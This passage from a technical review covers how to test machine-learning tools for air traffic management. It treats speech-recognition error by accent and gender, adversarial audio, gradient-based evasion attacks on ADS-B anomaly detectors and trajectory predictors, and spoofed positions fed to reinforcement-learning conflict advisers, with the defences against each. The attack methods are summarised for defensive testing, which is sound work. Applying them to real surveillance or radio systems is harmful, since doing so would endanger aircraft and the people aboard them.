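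Li and colleagues also had a language model write short descriptions of radio calls. The descriptions preserved only 52% of the numbers and mentioned the callsign in 71% of cases. A tool that summarises transmissions can therefore lose critical information even when the transcript is correct.

Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert (2026), in *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?*, trained a small model on 464 hours of speech from people playing air traffic control simulators online, none of it transcribed by hand. The model had an error of 21.1% on ATCO2, compared with 35.6% for an earlier model trained on a smaller amount of manually transcribed speech. The videos came from 17 countries, but 92% had European or North American accents, so the result is little evidence of how well the model handles speakers from elsewhere.

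Evidence from operational use is harder to find. In November 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight and Archer Aviation announced a tool that would show pilots transcripts of radio calls. Archer trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of real communications, but the companies had not released any accuracy figures, according to AVweb's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions*. No one appears to have published errors by accent from an operational trial, so buyers will have to measure these themselves or require the supplier to do so.

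### Differences between men and women

The 2022 study by Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues included a separate experiment on gender, using ATCOSIM. They trained and tested one model on men's speech and another on women's. With 3.5 hours of training data each, the models had error rates of 28.7% for men and 12.4% for women.

The experiment cannot isolate an effect of gender, partly because ATCOSIM has only ten speakers. If a model had an error rate of 15% for four men and 80% for a fifth, the average would be 28%. One person's accent or microphone could then account for most of the gap between men and women. The separate models for men and women also used different data for both training and testing, so the men's recordings may have been worse training material.

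Another test in the same study used one model for both groups, which removes the second problem. The model trained on American recordings had an error rate of 41.1% for men and 35.7% for women, and the model trained on Czech recordings had 32.5% and 24.6%. The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to between five and eight, but the voices still came from the same ten people.

In the Airbus challenge, the winning system also did better for women, with an error of 5.5% against 8.2% for men. But 78% of the women's transmissions came from controllers, for whom the system's error was 5.5%, compared with 10.5% for pilots. If only the speaker's job mattered, a group with that mix would have an error of about 6.6% (0.78 × 5.5% + 0.22 × 10.5%). The difference in jobs could therefore explain more than half of the gap between women and men. A fair comparison would compare men and women in the same job.

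### Deliberately altered audio

No experiment with deliberately altered air traffic control audio appears to have been published. The evidence that such attacks are possible comes from general speech recognition, and *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) surveys the attack methods.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, altered recordings so that a recogniser produced whatever sentence they chose. They hid the changes beneath louder sounds, where listeners could barely hear them, and succeeded every time. They also made versions that withstood the distortion of being played through the air, but only in simulation. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, found a single faint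 sound that caused errors when added to almost any speech. It also worked to a significant extent on a second recogniser not used to create it, so comparing the output of two recognisers may not expose an attack.

These attacks would probably be difficult over aviation radio, which carries a narrow range of frequencies and a lot of noise. They would be easier for an attacker inside the provider's voice network, who could alter the digital audio just before it reached the recogniser. The controller might then hear "one one zero" in the headset while the label showed 100. An attacker who impersonates a controller on the radio needs none of these techniques, because an accurate recogniser would transcribe the false instruction as spoken.

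A provider can test the tool by sending altered recordings through its own radio and network equipment, away from live traffic. The tests should also include ordinary interference and two people speaking at once, which are much more common than attacks and may cause the same errors.

### A test procedure for providers

The provider should first make sure that nobody's voice appears in both the training and test data. Van Doorn and colleagues measured an error of 1.17% on ATCOSIM when they split the recordings at random, and 3.88% when they tested on two speakers who were not in the training data. The random split alone would not have shown this increase, though some of it may be due to those two particular voices. The provider can use duty rosters to separate controllers. Pilots are harder to identify, but the provider can at least keep all transmissions from one flight in the same set and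 test on later dates than those used for training.

The provider should then score all transcripts in the same format and count errors separately for callsigns, levels, headings, speeds, runways and frequencies. It should break these counts down by accent, gender, job and radio quality. To isolate the effect of accent, it could ask people with different accents to read the same clearances through the same radio. Real traffic should still be the main test, because people speak differently when reading aloud.

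Each result also needs an uncertainty range. Suppose a test produces these figures for callsigns:

| Group | Callsigns spoken | Wrong | Error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pilots | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Foreign pilots | 200 | 14 | 7% | 4.2% to 11.4% |

The error rate for foreign pilots is more than twice as high, but the 95% range for the difference runs from just below zero to about eight percentage points. The provider should collect more recordings before concluding whether the tool works equally well for both groups.

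These ranges assume that every callsign is an independent test, which is too optimistic if a few people spoke most of them. With m callsigns from each speaker, the effective number of independent tests is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of callsigns and ρ measures how similar one speaker's results are to each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, then 200 callsigns from ten speakers are worth only about 42 independent ones. The same number from 100 speakers are worth about 167. Recording more people therefore helps much more than recording the same people for longer.

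Finally, the provider should test what happens when recognition fails. In a simulator, staff can play unreadable audio, use a callsign missing from the list of nearby aircraft and switch the recogniser off during busy traffic. The tool should leave a label blank when its confidence is low, and controllers should be able to type the entry without falling behind. The test should record how long the typing takes, how many wrong entries controllers miss and whether labels are left blank more often for any group of speakers. If the tool leaves labels blank mainly for foreign pilots, its error rate may look equal across groups even though most of the extra typing is for those flights.

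## Testing surveillance and trajectory models with manipulated inputs

Attackers can alter position data as well as audio. The changes in these evasion attacks can be small because the attacker tailors them to the model. The input to an ATM tool is usually a track, which is a series of positions, altitudes and speeds. Researchers have tested evasion attacks on detectors of false ADS-B data and on trajectory predictors, mostly with small sets of stored flights, so the results are preliminary.

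### Finding the most harmful change

Developers train a neural network by measuring its error on examples and calculating how the error would change if they adjusted each internal setting slightly. An attacker can make the same calculation for each input value. The resulting slopes form a gradient. A positive slope means that raising the value would increase the error, and a negative slope means that lowering it would.

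The fast gradient sign method uses these slopes to alter the input in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original input, such as a list of recent positions, and x′ is the altered one. J(x, y) is the model's error when the input is x and the correct answer is y, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that error with respect to the inputs. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1, −1 or 0. Each input value with a nonzero gradient therefore changes by ε in the direction that increases the error. Iterative versions take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, which usually increases the error more for the same maximum change.

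### A worked example: 10 metres in, 300 metres out

Suppose a model predicts how far east an aircraft will be in a few minutes by multiplying each of the last 60 reported positions by a weight and adding the results. Of these weights, 31 are 0.5 and 29 are -0.5, so they add up to 1. If the whole track shifts 10 metres east, the prediction also shifts 10 metres east. If each position is instead wrong by 10 metres east or west at random, most of the errors cancel, and the prediction is typically wrong by about 39 metres.

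In the worst case, the positions with positive weights shift east and the others shift west. Nothing cancels, and the prediction moves by

60 × 0.5 × 10 m = 300 m

The attack multiplied a 10-metre change by 30, but the resulting 300-metre error is only about 3% of the usual separation minimum of 5 nautical miles (9,260 metres). The table shows what larger changes would do. Its middle row uses the accuracy of ADS-B positions cited in *Test Data Generation for False Data Injection Attack Testing* (Cretin, Vernotte and colleagues, 2020), which is 0.05 nautical miles, or about 93 metres.

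| Shift in each position | Largest shift in the prediction | Share of the separation minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 300 m | 3% |
| 93 m | 2,790 m | 30% |
| 309 m | 9,270 m | 100% |

An error of 300 metres matters mainly in borderline cases. If two aircraft are going to pass 4.9 nautical miles apart, the error could raise the predicted distance to 5.06 and suppress a warning. The aircraft would then break the 5-nautical-mile separation rule, but only by 0.1 nautical miles.

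Conventional software can be sensitive in the same way. For example, a program might take two positions one minute apart and extend the line between them ten minutes ahead. Its prediction is 11 times the later position minus 10 times the earlier one, so shifting the two positions 10 metres in opposite directions moves the prediction by 210 metres. An engineer can calculate this sensitivity from the formula, but a neural network's effective weights differ from one track to the next, so a provider has to measure its sensitivity on many tracks.

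### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the model's files can calculate the gradient exactly. One who sees only the outputs can either build a substitute model and hope that the changes that mislead it also mislead the real one, or submit many altered inputs to the real model and observe the results. *DTP-Attack* (2026) presents an attack on trajectory predictors for road vehicles that submits altered inputs and needs to know only whether each attempt succeeded.

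Most published attacks assume more access than someone with only a radio transmitter would have. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) found that many trajectory prediction studies still focus on attackers who know everything about the model, although most automated driving systems are closed to outsiders. The gap between assumed and actual access may be wider in air traffic management, because an attacker with only a transmitter usually cannot see a provider's forecasts and so cannot tell which attempts worked. A dishonest employee of the supplier is more likely to have full knowledge of the model.

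### Attacks on detectors of false ADS-B data

Luo, Wang and colleagues, who also ran the *ADS-Bpois* poisoning study, report the most detailed aviation experiment in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models* (2024). They attacked four detectors that learn what normal flights look like. Two predict the next values in a track, and the other two compress the track and try to reconstruct it. All four raise an alarm when the received data differ too much from the model's prediction or reconstruction.

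The experimenters trained the detectors on 50 OpenSky flights and tested them on 40 more, with data every 10 seconds. In half of the test data, they simulated tampering: random position errors, a growing error in speed or altitude, or the aircraft's disappearance. They then applied the one-step gradient method, an iterative version and their own method, which also averages the gradient over neighbouring moments, limiting the change to 0.05 in every case.

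| Detector | Accuracy before the attack | After the one-step attack | After the strongest attack | Strongest attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (predicts) | 90.1% | 72.1% | 51.4% | 75.4% |
| GRU (predicts) | 90.0% | 73.2% | 52.0% | 77.9% |
| LSTM encoder-decoder (reconstructs) | 91.8% | 78.4% | 52.7% | 78.2% |
| Variational autoencoder (reconstructs) | 93.7% | 83.7% | 51.6% | 77.3% |

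The detectors' accuracy was near 50% because they raised alarms at almost everything, not because they were guessing. The variational autoencoder's false alarms rose from 5% to 91% of the normal data, while missed tampering fell from 7.7% to 2.4%. The attack increases the gap between the received data and the model's version of them, and these detectors treat a large gap as a sign of tampering. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker could make a detector useless, but not that an attacker could hide a false track from it. In real traffic, where nearly all data are genuine, the attacked detector would be wrong about nine times in ten. Staff would notice this quickly, but they might respond by switching the detector off.

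The attack also worked to some extent without access to the target detector. When Luo and colleagues allowed somewhat larger changes to the inputs, changes calculated for one detector reduced the accuracy of the other three by 29% to 37%. All four were trained on the same small set of flights, which may have made the attack easier to transfer.

The attack's effect over the radio is harder to judge because the figure of 0.05 has no physical unit. If the experimenters had rescaled each input to run from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.05 of a 40,000-foot altitude range would be 2,000 feet, twice the usual vertical separation. The strongest method also uses data from up to a minute after the moment it alters, which someone changing live broadcasts would not yet have. The method does not require the altered speed to match the distance between the altered positions, and the experiment did not include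 a comparison with radar.

### Attacks on trajectory predictors

*The attack and defense on aircraft trajectory prediction algorithms*, a 2022 Amsterdam study by van Iersel, Murrieta-Mendoza and colleagues, compared three models that predict an aircraft's future heading. The models were a deep neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and extreme gradient boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining error). Gradient boosting was the most robust to adversarial examples. Adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training data, appeared to help only against the weaker ones.

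A buyer should be cautious about choosing a tree model for this reason alone. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and an attacker must use another model's gradient or search by trial and error. A tree model may therefore do well in a test because the attack did not suit it. Heading errors also need to be converted into distance to judge the danger. An aircraft one degree off its predicted heading will be about one nautical mile from its predicted path after 60 miles. The study compared algorithms and was not designed to show that the altered tracks could be broadcast, flown or reconciled with radar.

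Two of the co-authors had earlier helped test six predictors, from logistic and support vector regression to deep networks, on 1,676 flights from FAA traffic-flow data. The attackers had full access to the models. Every altered track fooled the model it was made for, and 78% to 98% of the tracks made for one model also fooled another. The average change was between 0.010 and 0.024, again without a physical unit, so its practical size is unclear. A change of 0.01 would be about 1.1 kilometres if measured in degrees of latitude, but negligible if measured in feet of altitude.

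The experiment counted a prediction as fooled if it moved by more than a set threshold. The threshold had no unit, so a fooled prediction might have been wrong by metres or by miles. The experimenters concluded that deep models are more sensitive to attack than conventional ones, but their figures do not clearly support this. All six models failed every time, and logistic regression, a conventional method, needed the smallest average change. The inputs also included the time, which an attacker with only a transmitter could not freely set. The experimenters did not check the altered tracks against aircraft performance or radar.

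More recently, researchers have tried to make the altered tracks look more natural. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum Iterative Attack With Small Perturbation for 4D-Flight Trajectory Prediction*, attacked four recent models that predict an aircraft's position in three dimensions and time. Their method smooths the changes, and it disrupted the predictions of all four models with small alterations. Smoothing partly answers the objection about flight physics, but an aircraft may be unable to fly even a smooth path at its weight and altitude, and radar will still show its actual position.

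A model's accuracy on normal data gives little indication of these weaknesses. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared three kinds of model that predict paths through road intersections. All three had similarly low errors on normal data but differed in their sensitivity to attack. A provider choosing between two equally accurate aircraft trajectory predictors should therefore test both with altered inputs.

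### From a data file to a real aircraft

An attacker who sends false data by radio has fewer options than an experimenter who can change any number in a file. ADS-B usually reports altitude in steps of 25 feet, so rounding may remove a change of a few feet. *DAE* (2021), which presents a detector for air traffic data, describes covert changes to surveillance data as much more complex than jamming, because the false data must preserve the logic of the message flow and look probable.

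An aircraft must also be able to fly the altered track. A simple check is to compare the reported speed with the distance between positions. At 450 knots an airliner covers about 232 metres a second. If an attack moves one position 10 metres back and the next 10 metres forward, the aircraft appears to cover 252 metres in that second, a speed of about 490 knots. A single jump could pass as ordinary position error, but a regular pattern of them would look odd.

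Comparison with radar is usually the hardest test for an attacker to pass. Radar is too imprecise to expose a 10-metre shift in an aircraft's reported position, but a shift of several kilometres would be obvious. Ground receivers can also estimate the aircraft's position from when its message reaches each of them. *A Localization Approach for Crowdsourced Air Traffic Communication Networks* (2016) describes a method that flags an aircraft if its reported position differs from such an estimate by too much for too long. Darabseh, Khandker and Pöpper developed a method to detect reported positions that drift gradually.

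An attacker therefore has to choose between changes too small for radar to reveal and changes large enough to matter. In the linear example, the hidden change of 10 metres moved the prediction by only 300 metres. A neural network might be much more sensitive, but the aviation experiments do not show whether it is, because they leave out physical units, radar or both. An attacker does not face this choice over oceans, where there is no radar, or when working inside the provider's network and able to alter the track after it has been compared with radar.

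### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs by including them in its training. For each example, the developer looks for the change that most increases the error, then trains the model on the altered input with the original correct answer. The aim is to find the model settings θ that minimise the average, over all examples, of

max J(x + δ, y; θ), where no value in δ is larger than ε

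Here δ is the list of changes to the inputs. The method needs a lot of computation. If the search for each worst change takes ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

The protection is only partial. Luo and colleagues added 20 of the attacked flights to the training data and tested the detectors on the other 20. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose from about 52% to between 75% and 78%. The test used the same kind of attack as the training data, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can develop new ones. They do not report how the retrained detectors performed on unaltered flights.

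The experiment with six predictors suggests that this omission matters. Retraining reduced the share of altered tracks that fooled the models from 100% to between 73% and 86%, but it also increased their errors on normal flights, leaving accuracy between 53% and 69%. Few providers would accept worse daily forecasts for so little protection against an attack that may never happen. Before accepting a retrained model, a provider should ask for its error on normal flights, on the attack used in training and on at least one other attack.

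### Filtering the inputs

A filter smooths or corrects the track before it reaches the model. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), smoothing the tracks and training on more varied data reduced the error under attack by only 28%. Smoothing works best against changes that alternate from one position to the next, and does little against a steady drift because the drifting track is already smooth.

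Smoothing also delays the data. If a program replaces each position with the average of the last five, taken one second apart, the result is where the aircraft was two seconds ago. At 450 knots, that is 463 metres behind its true position, a larger error than the 300 metres in the linear attack. Tracking software can correct for the delay while the aircraft flies straight at a steady speed, but less well when it starts to turn or descend, which is when the controller most needs an accurate position.

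A filter can also adapt to the suspected attack. *DPAD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence for models that predict the movements of drones. The defence estimates how strongly the input has been altered, then passes it either to a model trained for that level of alteration or to the original model. This reduced prediction errors under attack by about 80% and kept accuracy high on unaltered data. Each prediction took 2.7 milliseconds, so processing 20 aircraft one after another would take about 55 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a controller's sector. The result has not yet been repeated for airliners, and the estimator is itself a learned model that an attacker could try to fool.

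### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proven limit on how far the output can move when the inputs change by no more than a stated amount. In the linear example, simple arithmetic shows that if no position shifts by more than 10 metres, the prediction cannot move by more than 300 metres. The bound holds for every attack up to that size, including attacks not yet invented.

One approach for a neural network is to calculate the range of values each layer could produce and pass that range to the next layer. The resulting bound is valid but often too wide. Suppose one part of a model doubles a position and another part subtracts the position once. A 10-metre shift in position changes the result by 10 metres, but bounding the two parts separately gives 20 plus 10, or 30 metres. Over many layers, this excess can grow until the bound is useless.

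Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the model. The software adds random noise to the track many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and uses the average or the median prediction. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the attacker's changes have a total length d (the square root of the sum of their squares), the median after the attack must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy predictions:

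Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Sixty shifts of 10 metres have a Euclidean length of 10 × √60, or about 77 metres. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 77 metres, the median under attack must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles. For the linear model, those percentiles are 300 metres either side of the median, which matches the direct calculation.

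With a noise standard deviation of 20 metres, the same attack would push the limits out to about the most extreme 1 in 20,000 predictions at each end, which take a very large number of runs to estimate. Much more noise would make the limits easier to estimate, but the model might no longer recognise a gentle turn. The guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence, because the software estimates the percentiles from a limited number of runs.

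In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this method on road-traffic predictors. It consistently made several models more robust without reducing their accuracy on normal data, and it required little extra computation. This is the most encouraging defence result, though aircraft predictors forecast minutes rather than seconds ahead and may respond differently to noise. A bound also applies only up to the stated size of change, so one calculated for shifts of 10 metres guarantees nothing when GNSS spoofing moves an aircraft's reported position by 5 kilometres.

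### Testing offline with altered recordings

A provider can study the effects of manipulated inputs without transmitting anything. It alters a copy of a real traffic recording, then runs both versions through the tool on a computer with no connection to live systems. FDI-T, the test framework that Cretin and colleagues describe, automates the alteration. The tester chooses a recording and specifies the changes, including which aircraft they affect and when they start and end. Since there was no public record of false-data attacks on air traffic to learn from, Cretin and colleagues argue that synthetic examples are the only option.

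| Alteration | Effect on the recording | What a provider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Changed values | One aircraft's altitude, speed or identity is false | Whether the tool notices values that disagree |
| Disappearance | Some or all of an aircraft's messages are missing | Whether the tool marks its data as old |
| Changed trajectory | An aircraft appears to follow another path | How far forecasts move, and whether anyone is warned |
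| Ghost aircraft | A track appears for an aircraft that does not exist | Whether checks against flight plans and radar work |
| Flooding | One aircraft seems to split into many | Whether the display and the tool remain usable |
| Replay | Messages from an earlier flight appear again | Whether detection depends only on the data looking realistic |

Cretin and colleagues tried the framework on a published type of detector, which they trained on European flights. They recreated five kinds of tampering that the detector's designers had used to test it. The detector caught four but missed the fifth, in which 80% of messages were missing. It also failed a new test in which an aircraft flying from Oslo to Paris appeared up to 100 kilometres from its real path, with the change spread over at least 60% of the flight.

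That deviation is almost eleven times the separation minimum, and producing it required no gradients. The detector probably missed it because it examined only 15 messages at a time. The test altered nearly 5,000 messages, so if the deviation grew steadily, it grew by only about 20 metres per message. A provider should therefore try simple, slow changes before paying for sophisticated attacks. Any radar in the area would have revealed the false path, and Cretin and colleagues noted that a person could have spotted the unusually smooth curve in the detector's scores.

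The altered recordings are not always realistic. FDI-T estimates the new path by interpolation and changes existing messages without adding any, so an aircraft given a longer path has to cover it in the same time, sometimes at an impossible speed. Cretin and colleagues say that this level of uncertainty would be unacceptable for gaining confidence in critical detection systems, and suggest connecting the framework to an aircraft simulator. Until that is done, a tester should check each altered track for impossible speeds, climbs and turns, because impossible flights make the detector's test too easy.

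The recording should also include radar data, which the tester leaves unaltered. Repeating the test without radar shows what could happen over an ocean. The provider should then count the effects that matter to staff. Suppose a tester alters 500 tracks and 400 predictions move by more than 100 metres. Only six of those changes affect whether the tool warns of a conflict, and comparison with radar exposes four of the six. A laboratory might report that 80% of the alterations succeeded, but the provider has only the two undetected cases to investigate, or 0.4% of the altered tracks.

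Staff should label the altered recordings clearly and keep them apart from the ordinary archive. Otherwise, someone may later mistake them for recordings of real flights and contaminate a model's training data.

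## Testing conflict-resolution advice when aircraft positions are false

A conflict-resolution adviser recommends a turn, climb or change of speed, then makes a new recommendation seconds later, when the aircraft have moved, so the harm from a false position depends on what it recommends next. A trajectory predictor makes one forecast at a time, so a tester can express the effect of a false position as an error in miles.

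### How an adviser learns in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains an adviser by trial and error in a simulator. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, set out the standard terms. The state is the information the adviser receives, such as the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft. An action is one of the instructions it can recommend. After each action the simulator returns a reward, for example 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision. The policy is the rule that links states to actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total

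G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is a reward and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and one decision a second, a collision a minute ahead counts for about 55% of its full penalty, and one four minutes ahead for only 9%. Many advisers estimate this total for every possible action (the action's Q-value) and recommend the action with the highest one.

The simulator can calculate rewards from the aircraft's true positions during training, but in service the adviser has only the reported positions, so nothing corrects it when those positions are wrong.

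### A conflict that disappears

Suppose two airliners at the same altitude are flying in opposite directions on parallel tracks 4.6 nautical miles apart, where the minimum separation is 5. Spoofing shifts the reported position of one of them 0.6 miles away from the other. The tracks now appear to be 5.2 miles apart, so the data show no conflict and give the adviser no basis for recommending a turn. A conventional conflict detector would also miss the conflict.

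The effect of a shift depends on its direction. A shift of 0.6 miles along the track would change when the aircraft appear to pass each other, but not how far apart they appear to be as they pass. A shift of the same size at 60 degrees to the line between the tracks would add only 0.3 miles to that distance, and the apparent 4.9 miles would still trigger a warning. If spoofing moved both aircraft by the same amount in the same direction, the distance between them would stay at 4.6 miles.

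Raising the alert threshold from 5 miles to 6 restores the warning, because the apparent distance of 5.2 miles is less than 6. The higher threshold protects against any shift that adds no more than one mile to the apparent distance, but it also produces unnecessary alerts. If ten pairs of aircraft a day pass within each one-mile range of distance, a threshold of 5 miles produces 50 alerts a day and a threshold of 6 produces 60. The ten extra alerts are for pairs that would have passed at a permitted distance. The real increase could be larger, since controllers often separate aircraft by only a little more than the minimum.

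### When correct positions return

A single false report may do no harm if the next one is correct. At 450 knots, an aircraft that turns five degrees away from the other track moves about 0.65 miles sideways each minute. The table shows the result for different starting times, ignoring the time the turn takes.

| Turn begins before the aircraft pass | Distance gained | Passing distance |
|---|---|---|
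| 4 minutes | 2.6 miles | 7.2 miles |
| 1 minute | 0.7 miles | 5.3 miles |
| 30 seconds | 0.3 miles | 4.9 miles |

If the false position lasts for only one update, four minutes before the aircraft pass, the adviser can recommend the turn a few seconds later and still leave plenty of time. If it lasts until 30 seconds before they pass, a five-degree turn is no longer enough, and a ten-degree turn would be enough only if the pilots had already begun it.

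Recovery is harder when the adviser has acted on the false position. It might have recommended that a third aircraft climb into airspace that only appeared free, and that instruction remains in force after the data are correct again. Some advisers also take their own previous action as an input, so a wrong decision can directly influence the next one.

### Attacking an adviser at the right moments

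Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, tested an adviser for free flight, in which an aircraft chooses its own path without a controller. In their two-dimensional simulator, one aircraft must reach a target while crossing 3 to 25 routes, each flown by one other aircraft at a constant heading and speed. The adviser chooses from nine actions, each combining a left turn, a right turn or no turn with a faster, slower or unchanged speed.

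Their main idea was to estimate two values for each action, one for reaching the target and one for safety. The adviser discards actions with a low safety value and picks the best of the rest. Users can also inspect the safety value, which was 0.135 in an open situation and about −0.001 in one where aircraft were close together. The best version received data on only the three nearest aircraft and was trained with varying amounts of traffic. The table shows the results for 500 test cases with ten routes and accurate data.

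| Adviser | Collision rate | Average steps to target |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 15.0% | 203 |
| Single value, nearest aircraft, varied traffic | 11.8% | 217 |
| Separate safety value | 11.8% | 325 |
| Separate safety value, nearest aircraft, varied traffic | 2.0% | 316 |

"Collision" here means a near mid-air collision. Even the best adviser had about ten in 500 flights before anyone attacked it, so it is far from ready for a provider to use.

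The experimenters then altered the adviser's inputs with a gradient-based attack. When they attacked only at moments when the adviser strongly favored one action, attacking 25% of the steps raised the collision rate as much as attacking every step. Timing matters because most actions are about equally safe in open airspace, while one wrong choice near another aircraft can cause a collision.

The best adviser was also the most vulnerable to this timed attack, because its more accurate values better identified the critical moments. An attacker would need access to the model to use those values. The attack could also change inputs that a radio transmitter could not, including the location of the target. The attack's size (0.03) has no stated physical unit. Wang and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. It shows that the timing of false data can matter more than the amount, but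 it does not show how many miles of displacement would cause a collision.

### Switching between policies

A policy that performs well under one strength of attack may perform badly under another. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) therefore trained five policies for a simulated drone and let software switch between them. One was a standard policy, and the other four were trained while an opponent controlled between 10% and 40% of each action.

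The switching method keeps a record of how well each policy withstands attack. For each decision, it draws a random score for every policy, based on that record, and uses the policy with the highest score. A policy with a short record gets more variable scores, so the software still tries it occasionally. Older results gradually count for less, so the software can switch policies when the attack changes.

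The policies trained with one moving obstacle and faced four in the tests. Over 100 flights under a gradient-based attack, switching produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than a single policy trained on attacked observations, and about 10% more than a policy trained with an opponent that sometimes took control. The 5% difference may be due to chance. If the counts were 85 and 80 out of 100, the 95% range would run from roughly 5 fewer conflict-free flights to 15 more. The number of conflicts varied less with the single policy trained on attacked observations.

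Panda and Guo ran a separate spoofing test, which shifted the drone's position by 0.04 to 0.06 units at each step. The shift was about 3% of the drone's 1.5-unit protected radius, equivalent to about 0.17 miles of a 5-mile separation minimum. Switching between policies earned the highest rewards, but the reward combines safety with path length, and they did not report data on conflicts for this test. The method would also be difficult to use in service, because it learned its scores by comparing each policy's values with and without the attack, and a tool in service has no unattacked copy of the data.

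A follow-up study, *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025), tested drone policies on positions with a constant error. The standard policy did better than several policies that had been trained against other disturbances, so a policy described as "robust" may not be robust to false positions. A new policy, trained on gradually stronger attacks, completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the earlier robust policies. However, a mission counted as complete if the drone arrived within 500 steps, even if it had come too close to something on the way.

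### Training with disturbed positions

The clearest safety results come from simulated delivery drones in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that avoids conflicts by changing speed. In the second stage of training, they replaced some observations with harmful false ones containing position errors of up to 60 metres in each direction. They counted passing within 100 metres as a near-collision.

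| Observations that were false | Standard policy | Policy trained with false positions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | Almost no near-collisions | Almost no near-collisions |
| 35% | Rising | Almost no near-collisions |
| 95% | About 18 per run | About 5 per run |

The first row is good evidence that a policy can recover from false observations. The standard policy had no special training, but it still performed adequately when a quarter of its observations were false, because most of the others were correct and the false ones came at random. In the free-flight experiment, false data in a quarter of the steps did as much harm as constant attack because the attacker chose which steps to attack. The simulators differ too much for a direct comparison, but a tester should try both random and well-timed errors.

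The extra training worked only when its parts were combined. One part rewarded the policy for giving the same advice whether aircraft positions were true or false, which a policy can do by ignoring the traffic. Another part kept the policy close to the original. Without that second part, near-collisions were frequent even with accurate data.

Zongo and colleagues warn that their false positions were independent from one second to the next, whereas a real spoofer often shifts the position slowly and smoothly. They expect the benefit to shrink as attacks become more persistent. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes a slow attack of this kind on a drone that avoids the sudden jumps monitors look for. In the airliner example, a slow drift could hide the conflict until it was too late for a gentle turn.

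### Why an independent check can fail too

A provider might add a simple program, coded independently of the adviser, that calculates the passing distance each recommendation would produce and blocks any advice that leaves it below 5 miles. But if the program receives the same false position as the adviser, it also calculates 5.2 miles and approves the advice.

A false position used by both the adviser and the check can cancel most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose each misses 1 conflict in 100 for unrelated reasons, so together they miss 1 in 10,000. If a false position also hides 1 conflict in 1,000 from both, the combined rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. Improving the check's rule would barely reduce that figure, but using a position from radar could reduce it more. Altitude can also help, because aircraft normally report an altitude measured from air pressure, which GNSS spoofing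 does not change. A check could require 1,000 feet of vertical separation whenever the horizontal positions are in doubt.

A safety rule may add little even when it uses more cautious position data. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared two safeguards for a drone policy trained on accurate positions. Both safeguards first adjusted the position data to place each pair of drones closer together by the largest error considered likely. One then used a rule based on distance and closing speed to override unsafe actions. The other gave the worst-case positions to the policy and followed its advice.

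The rule made almost no difference, while the second safeguard cut near-collisions by 90%. The rule may have had little effect because it looked only one second ahead, and a speed change moves a drone less than three metres in that time. The policy had learned to act earlier. In the airliner example, the second safeguard would reduce the apparent distance from 5.2 miles to 4.6, so the system would detect the conflict. Like a higher alert threshold, it fails if the error is larger than assumed and may cause unnecessary manoeuvres if the positions are accurate.

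In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) had earlier improved safety in simulation by estimating the adviser's uncertainty and disturbing its inputs during operation.

| Defence | Best safety evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training with disturbed positions | About 5 near-collisions per run instead of 18 | Less help expected against slow drift |
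| Switching between policies | About 5% to 10% more conflict-free flights | Learns its scores from unattacked data |
| Rule that overrides actions | Almost no improvement | Depends on the rule and its data |
| Worst-case positions | 90% fewer near-collisions | Fails if the error exceeds the assumed limit |

A provider could combine the first and last of these, but it would still need a second source of position.

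### From simulated drones to human controllers

These simulations can show that a policy is sensitive to false positions and can compare defences under the same conditions, but they cannot give the probability that a controller using the tool would lose separation. An error of 60 metres is 60% of the drones' minimum distance but less than 1% of the airliners' 5 miles, so the near-collision counts for drones do not apply to airliners.

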